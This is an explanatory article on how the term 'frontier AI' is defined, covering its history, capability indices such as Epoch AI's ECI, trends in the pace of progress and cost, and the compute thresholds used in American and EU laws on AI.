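# What "frontier AI" means, and why building it is a matter of exploration

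## What does "frontier AI" mean, and where did the term come from?

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. These are mostly large models that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks using other programs. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. The term is relative, so the group changes whenever a developer releases a more capable system.

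In November 2026 the frontier included Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and the newest Gemini 4 models from Google, all released within ten days of each other, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Which of them was the most capable depended on the test. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, but only at its maximum setting. At a lower setting it tied with its rivals, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put Astra first on their own benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. Models do not stay in the lead for long. OpenAI alone had started three new families of models since April,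 the latest in early September, according to its article *The demand for frontier intelligence*.

### The vocabulary of training

Nearly every frontier system is built on a foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, introduced the term for a model that learns from broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them.

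In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text and computer code, often with images as well. The model's task is usually to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue any text but is awkward to use, so the developer shapes it in post-training, for example by training it further on good answers to questions or by making it more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

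Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and receives a reward based on how well the attempt worked, such as whether the program passed its tests. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Specialists call the model's own trials during RL "exploration". These trials differ from the experiments that a developer's researchers run, in which they train many smaller or partial models to compare methods before committing to one design. The final training run is the one that produces the released model.

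A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that all this adjusting takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took more. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's terms, lists a definition of frontier models as those within a factor of ten of GPT-4, with a lower limit of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This implies roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. A single chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need more than six hundred years for that, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

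Compute matters to the definition of the frontier because it is a rough stand-in for ability. The policy researchers Toner and Fist pointed out in 2023 that the two are closely correlated for a given type of model. Compute is also much easier to measure than ability.

### From an adjective to a class of models

"Frontier" described advanced technology long before anyone applied it to AI. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, quotes a 1955 example from the *Oxford English Dictionary* that applies the word to guided missiles. The post's search of news and academic databases found the first clear uses of "frontier AI" in 2018, several of them in reports from or about China. That March, *China Daily* reported the science minister's plan to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". The first academic articles to use the phrase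 appeared in 2019, by Chinese authors writing on medicine and finance. In all of these, "frontier" describes research or technology in general, not yet a specific class of models that a rule could apply to.

That narrower use dates from 2023, and people have disagreed about who introduced it. Shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, Jack Stilgoe, a critic of the summit's agenda, wrote that OpenAI had coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked for the source and said that the first proper definition he could find was in a paper from July. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had "loosely" defined the frontier in May. It said that a frontier model had to come close to, or exceed, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and differ from other models in its scale, its design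 or its resulting mix of abilities. The lead author worked at Google DeepMind, and the co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. OpenAI's staff therefore helped give the term its technical meaning, but they share the credit for the definition, and the phrase itself is older.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, became the standard reference. Seven of its twenty-four authors had also signed the May paper, but its definition is of a different kind. It defines frontier models as very capable foundation models that "could have dangerous capabilities", serious enough to put public safety and global security at severe risk. Its examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, and escaping human control through deception. The definition excludes narrow models,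 even dangerous ones. The paper gives the example of a drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit such systems better.

Anderljung and colleagues deliberately used the word "could" in their definition, because many of the precautions they proposed have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. But a model can meet that definition on very little evidence. The version that Toner and Fist quote is stricter, requiring "good reason to believe" that the model could have dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a regulator to use. As a practical first step, they suggested looking at foundation models that advance the state of the art, and identifying them by their very large training compute.

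On 26 July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. The Forum dropped danger from the definition of frontier models, defining them as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read strictly, this excludes the best existing model and covers only the next one to surpass it. The Forum has since adopted a looser definition, the general-purpose models that make up the state of the art, and uses a twelve-month rule to decide which companies can join.

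The British government used both kinds of definition within about two months. In September 2023 it announced that its Foundation Model Taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and explained "frontier AI" in terms of dangerous capabilities, much as Anderljung and colleagues had. For the November summit it used a purely comparative definition, which *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reproduces: general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The phrase "match or exceed" fixes the flaw in the Forum's first definition.

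Sixteen companies then signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The text, as given in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can perform a wide range of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The main change from the earlier summit's wording is the addition of "systems", which extends the definition to the product built around a model.

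Stilgoe also thought that the government had let industry set the agenda, and that "frontier" risks drew attention away from harms that people already suffered. The word does have flattering associations. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects it with discovery, innovation and Kennedy's "New Frontier", and suggests that people who use it may seem closer to industry than they otherwise would.

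### Two senses of the word

By the autumn of 2023 "frontier AI" had two meanings, which Toner and Fist distinguished after a series of workshops with academics, companies and civil society. In the relative sense, frontier models are those at or beyond the current cutting edge, which "push into the unknown". In the risk sense, they are all models above a certain risk threshold. Toner and Fist also distinguished a "thin" relative frontier, which includes only models with unprecedented capabilities or scale, from a "thicker" one, which also includes some models slightly behind.

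The difference is easy to put in symbols. Let c(m) be the capability of a model m, and C(t) the highest capability that any model has reached by date t. In the relative sense, m is at the frontier when c(m) ≥ C(t) − d, where d is the width of the band: zero for the thin frontier, something more for the thicker one. C(t) never falls, so as long as progress continues every model drops out sooner or later. In the risk sense, m belongs when its riskiness r(m) is at least some fixed level R, and the date does not come into it. (Capability is not really one number. Shevlane and colleagues admitted in a footnote that even "average capabilities" would call for many judgements about which tests to count and how to weight them.)

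GPT-4 shows how a model can be frontier AI in one sense and not the other. In March 2023 it was at the thin frontier. By the end of 2026 OpenAI had replaced it several times, and no sensible width would keep it in the group. Yet GPT-4 could still help a fraudster or a writer of malicious software as much as before, because its parameters have not changed. If a regulator had set R just below GPT-4's level in 2023, GPT-4 would still count as frontier AI today. The class could only grow, because it would also include every later model that poses at least as much risk, even small and cheap ones that no one would think of as advanced.

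Anderljung and colleagues expected the assessed risk of a released model to change as people discovered new abilities in it or found ways to enhance it. An attacker also gains less from an old model when a better one is available to them. But GPT-4 did not become harmless when a rival overtook it. At first, even the best model in the world did not clearly count as a "frontier" model under Anderljung and colleagues' definition. In July 2023, in the paper that made the term standard, they judged that the foundation models then in use did not yet seem to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet it, though they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might.

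Toner and Fist saw the appeal of the risk sense, since risk is the reason for regulating at all, but they recommended the relative one. (Fist also co-wrote the July paper.) They argued that how the most advanced models will develop is highly uncertain, and that a government's most feasible response is to require information from the companies building them. The Seoul commitments draw on both senses. They use the relative sense to determine which models are covered, while one of the commitments, as summarized in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, is to set thresholds of unacceptable risk. Read literally, the commitments could stop covering a model once newer models surpass it.

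*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led with a Chinese colleague, still mixes capability and risk in its account of frontier AI. It defines the term by capability, with no fixed limit on parameters or compute, but adds that such systems may create major risks that are hard to anticipate fully. It also extends the term to specialised models and to agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps. Anderljung and colleagues had excluded narrow models, while Toner and Fist had left open whether they count, using the protein-folding model AlphaFold as their example.

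### Neighbouring terms

"Foundation model" describes how a model is made and what people can do with it. Many foundation models are small or old, and a model remains one even after newer models surpass it. "General-purpose AI", the term in the European Union's AI Act, describes the range of tasks a model can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier AI as the subset of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art, which matches the relative sense. Some statutes define that subset by the amount of compute used in training.

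Frontier AI is defined by comparison with other AI systems, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually defined by comparison with people. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects many definitions of AGI, and in most of them it would equal or exceed human performance across a wide range of mental tasks, or outperform humans at most economically valuable work. There was a frontier in 2020, when hardly anyone thought that AGI existed, and there would still be one after AGI arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced the beginning of an "AGI era", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported. GPT-6 Astra's place at the frontier did not depend on whether that was right, and the company released a successor in November.

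Companies also use "frontier" more loosely, to mean the most advanced models they offer. In OpenAI's study, "frontier models" are the company's large reasoning models. The average active business user sent these models 3.5 times as many requests a week in late November 2026 as in late April.

### Why the relative sense leads to exploration

A model that goes beyond all earlier ones has properties that nobody has yet observed. This is why Shevlane and colleagues required a frontier model to be different as well as capable. They counted researchers' poorer understanding of novel models as a source of risk in its own right. The point applies most strongly at the thin frontier. A company that catches up with a rival's year-old model can at least look at how that model behaves, and an old model above some fixed level of risk may have been in public use for years.

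Language models have surprised people in this way before. Users can get GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, to do a task by describing it in their prompt. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* found only very faint signs of this ability in the smaller GPT-2. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) notes that in 2017 few people expected the language models of 2022 to add and multiply three-digit numbers without being trained to. The paper concludes that what the models of 2027 would be able to do was also unknown.

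The uncertainty continues after training. A language model accepts any text as input, so a whole area of competence can go unnoticed until someone happens to type something that reveals it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) concludes that the makers of a finished model may be unaware of most of its capabilities. Small changes in the wording of a request can also change the results a great deal, so a failed test is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

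But a property that nobody has observed may still be predictable, just as engineers may know very well how a bridge will behave even if it is longer than any built before. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* reports that a model's overall error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute in the right proportions, but that performance on a particular task may change abruptly. How far building a frontier model is exploration therefore depends on how much of what people care about in the model can be predicted from the smooth fall in overall error.

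## Which models are at the frontier, and is that where progress is fastest?

A relative definition of frontier AI does not settle how far a model may fall behind the best one and still count. Two working definitions set the limit at a year.

Under its membership rule, the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. The Forum made this definition broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

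*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the leading AI companies. It defines a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best. The paper recommends a basic level of audit for frontier AI in general and a stricter level for the companies closest to the state of the art. In the stricter audits, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

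A one-year limit avoids having to choose how many points of ability matter. In the symbols used earlier, the width of the band becomes d = C(t) − C(t − 1 year), the amount the best models gained over the past year. The band widens when progress speeds up, and it would shrink to nothing within a year if progress stopped.

The Forum's rule also makes it easy to tell when a model leaves the group, which is twelve months after the first better model enters wide use. GPT-4 was the best model for about a year from March 2023, so it stayed in the group for about two years. A model that led for only a week would stay for a year and a week.

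### One score from many tests

Applying either definition requires measuring capability, and no single benchmark stays useful for long. When a test is new and hard, nearly every model scores close to zero, and a few years later nearly every new model scores close to 100%. In both cases, it is hard to tell from the scores which model is better.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this. The index combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into one score per model. The approach came out of a joint project with researchers at Google DeepMind.

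For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to the score it should get. In its usual form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. A statistical procedure estimates the values for all models and all benchmarks together, looking for those that best match the real results. This works because the tests overlap. If an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, a third model that took both connects them.

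Suppose, with invented numbers, that two benchmarks have a = 0.2 and difficulties of 130 and 155. A model with a capability of 150 should score 98% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. A model at 160 should score 99.8% and 73%. The hard test separates the models clearly, but the difference on the easy one could be luck.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A ten-point gain is meant to represent the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

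The index has the same faults as the benchmarks it draws on. Developers can choose which results to publish, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. It is harder to correct for developers training their models to do well on popular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A very specialised model may score low even if it is excellent at its one task.

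Still, a single number is a reasonable summary if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. A January 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that benchmark scores are well correlated, even across different fields.

### The twelve-month rule in practice

OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro on 7 October 2025, and it has an ECI of 150.5 in a table that Epoch AI published in July 2026. It passed on 3 September 2026, when the best model that had been out for at least a year was GPT-5, at 150.0. It fails on 4 December 2026, because the best model of that age is now Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.4.

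GPT-5 Pro had dropped out of the frontier on 18 November, not because the model had changed but because the bar rose when Gemini 3 Pro completed its first year. The bar will rise again, to 154.7, on 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro will have been out for a year.

Half a point is too small a margin to be conclusive, though. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can change when other models get new results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an Epoch AI analysis first published in December 2025, 153.4 in the July table and 153.1 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Shifts of this size are enough to move some models across the line. The table applies the rule as of 4 December 2026 to the July and September scores.

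| Model | July scores (bar: 153.43) | September scores (bar: 153.06) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.48, out | 150.29, out |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 153.41, out | 152.16, out |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 153.19, out | 153.55, in |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 154.57, in | 152.56, out |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 161.00, in | 162.48, in |

With the July scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misses the frontier by 0.02 points. In the September data, Gemini 3 Pro's 90% interval runs from 151.3 to 155.1. The middle three models in the table all score within that range, so nobody knows whether they are at the frontier.

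Using one index also simplifies the Forum's rule, which covers a range of benchmarks and allows for high-risk assessments. A model that falls short on the ECI might qualify because it is unusually good at finding security flaws.

Only models near the bar are in doubt. In the September data, eight developers had at least one model above the December bar: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. The best model from France's Mistral was more than ten points below it. At the top, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 16 September put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The successors that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November would have to be far worse than these models to fall below the bar.

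### How fast the best models improve

Frontier models are the most capable by definition, but capability does not necessarily grow fastest at the frontier.

Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. These models are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Among models without this training, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data by date instead and found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. By either method, progress at the frontier is now roughly twice as fast as before.

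The trend has also held for one later model. Epoch AI fitted its line to record-setting models up to June 2026, and the line reaches 165.3 on 3 September. GPT-6 Astra, released early that month, scored 166.

It is uncertain how general the speed-up is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, checking how well each curve predicted withheld results. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the time horizons published by METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth measure did not. It was based on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. There was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could have missed an acceleration.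 The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress may not have sped up as much in fields without such checks.

METR's time horizon is easier to picture than an index. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, the time horizon roughly doubled with every five-point gain. If that relation still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months. In January 2026, METR estimated a faster doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, though it later corrected some recent values downwards.

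In the spring of 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon therefore cannot show whether progress at the frontier has sped up or slowed down since then.

Individual benchmarks can make progress look even more dramatic. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier. On the ECI, the two models are about 11 or 12 points apart, which is less than a year of progress at the current rate. A leap this large is expected when models pass through the steep part of a benchmark's S-shaped curve. Before or after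 that part, the same improvement in capability would hardly have changed the score.

The lead also changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with the median lead lasting about seven weeks. After GPT-4's year at the top, OpenAI's o1 led longest, for a little over three months. Under the Forum's rule, a model that leads for seven weeks counts as a frontier model for about fourteen months.

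Frequent changes in the lead are weak evidence of fast progress, however. If a company splits one large improvement into three releases, the lead may change three times while capability rises no faster. GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 in first place with a gain of less than half a point. A change in the lead also doesn't always mean that a rival has caught up, since OpenAI made ten of the thirteen reasoning models that set an ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026.

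Frequent releases can also hide progress. GPT-5 disappointed some people because it seemed only slightly better than the models just before it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) points out that GPT-5 was a major leap from GPT-4, as GPT-4 had been from its predecessor, but more models had come out between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### What happens behind the frontier

The most striking change behind the frontier is in price. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price at which customers could buy levels of performance that leading models had reached on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year, which means it halved about every ten weeks.

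The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. The steepest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. The price of a finished task may fall more slowly, because a reasoning model can produce many tokens before it answers.

Prices at the frontier have sometimes gone up. GPT-6 Astra launched at two and a half times the current price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. The Decoder described Claude Fable 5 as twice the cost for 5.7% more performance. But Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic offered before it.

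It is disputed whether high costs at the frontier will last. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers have nearly exhausted the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning. Further gains would then come mainly from giving models more time to work on each problem, which customers would pay for at every use. According to a reply published by Epoch AI, the cost per use can be significant at first but is unlikely to remain a burden, because the price of any given level of capability drops so quickly. Both could be right, since customers who always want the newest capability would keep paying high prices, while those who can wait a year would avoid them.

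Training gets cheaper as well. Epoch AI estimates that better techniques and data make a model of a given ability about three times cheaper to develop each year. DeepSeek's V3, for example, became the best open pre-trained model of its time with a tenth of the compute that Meta had used for Llama 3. (Companies at the frontier use such savings too, to train something better for the same money, so part of the fall in cost is frontier progress seen from behind.)

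In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. The lag varies by date and field. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, appeared in January 2025, about five weeks after OpenAI first passed R1's ECI score. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, came seven months after Gemini 3 Pro passed GLM-5.2's score. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. If open-weight developers do train harder for the benchmarks, the true lag is longer than these figures.

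Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card are also catching up. By the end of 2025, the best open ones trailed the frontier by a year or less.

Models behind the frontier improve faster than frontier models only while the lag shrinks, no matter how short it is. If open-weight models always stay four months behind, their capability follows the same curve as the frontier's, four months later, and rises at the same rate.

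Some developers have gained on the frontier, while others have fallen behind. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the best ECI score rose by 15 points. Moonshot started far behind, with Kimi K2 at 140.6, and reached 157.3 with Kimi K3, a gain of almost 17 points. xAI's Grok 4 was within a point of the record at the start, but its successor a year later scored only 7 points higher. Another version added two more points in August. The difference between Moonshot's gain and the frontier's is within the uncertainty of the scores, but the comparison shows that being near the frontier does not guarantee faster progress.

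Progress is therefore fastest at the frontier only on some measures. New abilities appear there first, by definition, and scores on the hardest benchmarks rise most there because weaker models still fail them. Progress at the frontier has also sped up. But in ECI points per year, the frontier is not clearly improving faster than the developers behind it. If progress means getting the same ability for less money, it is fastest well behind the frontier, where prices have fallen by a factor of ten or more a year.

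### Different leaders in different fields

These comparisons treat capability as one number, which becomes misleading near the top. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general ECI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, meaning it did as well on those tests as a model with a general score of 170 would be expected to do. It scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Astra's two scores were six points apart, while the two models' general scores differed by only two. A different mix of tests could easily put Fable 5.1 first.

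That happened at the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), whose Intelligence Index uses other benchmarks and ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second that same month. OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". On a third set of tests, the Artificial Analysis index for coding agents, Astra matched the older Fable 5 at a lower cost. Each of these statements can be accurate for its own tests, because "software engineering" covers many kinds of work.

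An older model can still lead on part of a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on simulated office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Astra did better analysis than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, but Sol's work remained the best presented of any model.

This is consistent with the finding that abilities go together. Across the whole range of models, from a small one at 110 to Astra at 166, a model that is much better at mathematics is nearly always better at programming too. But the top few models differ so little overall that their order depends on each one's particular strengths. The frontier is then better thought of as a group of models in which none beats another in every field.

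This matters for the twelve-month rule mostly in edge cases. A general-purpose model can fall well short of the rule on the general index and still outperform every year-old model in one dangerous field. The Forum's definition could still include such a model because it refers to high-risk assessments.

### Models that the public cannot use

Rankings cover only the models that someone has been able to test, so they may leave out the most capable ones. Developers finish a model some time before releasing it, and they may restrict it to selected customers or their own staff.

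The delay before public release can be short. AINews (2026) reported that only a small group of trusted partners could use GPT-5.6 when OpenAI announced it in late June 2026. Epoch AI gives the model's release date as 9 July, so the public frontier was behind the real one for about two weeks.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is a longer-lasting case. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 alongside Fable 5 and claimed that it had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model, but restricted access to it. Outsiders could not independently check the claim because, as *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* noted, evaluators could not test a model that was not public.

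They could test Fable 5, which according to Anthropic has the same base model plus extra safeguards. The safeguards can block requests on subjects such as biology or cybersecurity, or pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. In the tests for the Artificial Analysis index, it happened in about 8% of tasks, mainly on science questions. An evaluator then had to count the task as a failure or accept the weaker model's answer. Either way, the result measures the product the public can buy, and the underlying model may be more capable. Results also depend on the harness, the software that manages a model's tools and attempts during a test.

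A restricted model can still affect people who have no access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and partner organisations were already using it to find and fix them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing is consistent with Mythos having found them but doesn't prove it.

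The two working definitions handle unreleased models differently. Under the Forum's rule, an unreleased model can count as a frontier model, but models are compared only with those in wide use. Brundage and colleagues measure from the state of the art, which could include models that only their developers have seen. If the best internal model were three months ahead of anything public, a model ten months behind the public leader would be thirteen months behind the state of the art and would no longer count. Outsiders could not tell without knowing the size of the internal lead. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine AI systems that companies use internally too, since a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

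## How do laws draw the line, and what does the line miss?

A developer needs to know whether a law will apply to a new model, ideally before spending a hundred million dollars to train it. The twelve-month rule doesn't help much, because a model's status under it depends partly on what rivals release while the model is in training.

A law needs a firmer test of what counts as a frontier model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper for policymakers, explains that when a statute leaves the term vague, some companies spend money complying with rules that don't apply to them, while others break the rules by mistake and are penalized. Vagueness also leaves the public less protected and leads to more lawsuits over who should have complied.

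Training compute is a much clearer criterion. A developer can estimate it in advance from the planned size of the model and its training data, and an inspector can check it afterwards from records of which chips ran and for how long. It also tracks performance more closely than the number of parameters or the amount of data, which a law could use instead, and is harder to manipulate. Its main weakness, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, is that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

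### Where the figure of 10²⁶ came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. The first definition described dangerous abilities, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. The second, which applied until the Department of Commerce wrote technical conditions, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies could use the second definition to work out whether they had to report to the government.

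Maldonado, a critic of the current definitions, pointed out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had reached 10²⁶ at the time. That figure is about five times the estimate given earlier for GPT-4. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but by then the figure had spread to California.

Two versions of SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have responded to technical progress in opposite ways. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. It would have covered more models as techniques improved, and a developer could not have escaped it by finding a more efficient method. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance clause and required that a model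 above 10²⁶ operations also cost more than $100 million to train. This final version would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper. If 10¹⁸ operations cost a dollar, a run of 10²⁶ costs exactly $100 million. At half that price, only runs above 2 × 10²⁶ would have been covered.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They wanted lawmakers to be able to change a threshold's number, and to replace the metric if it stopped working.

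### The current laws

California enacted SB 53 three months later. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of frontier models must publish a short report with each new model, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk as the possibility that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

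Stricter duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must explain how they decide whether a model's capabilities are dangerous and must cover the models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, was at first quite different from California's law. To be covered, a model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The act also covered cheaper models distilled from such a model if the distillation took more than $5 million of compute. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost floor and the distillation clause and adopted California's wording. They also replaced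 a test of a company's compute spending with a test of its revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. It goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 and setting a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical".

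The European Union's AI Act sets a lower, less rigid line. It classes a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if the model has "high-impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have them, but Maldonado explains that the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line, considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of users.

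In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. The draft keeps the 10²⁶ line but applies only to developers with revenue above $50 million. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI development.

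The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, contains the safety rules. Its obligations depend on what a system can do, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By mid-September, none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a vote on a combined bill was possible in December.

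### A model between the two lines

Take a model with 300 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text. Suppose it is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training takes

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is more than five times the European line and just over half the American one. In Europe the developer has to follow the rules for systemic risk or show that they should not apply. In California, New York and Illinois the model does not count as a frontier model, however well it performs. The developer can calculate this months before training starts, and can also see that training the same model on 56 trillion tokens would put it over the American line.

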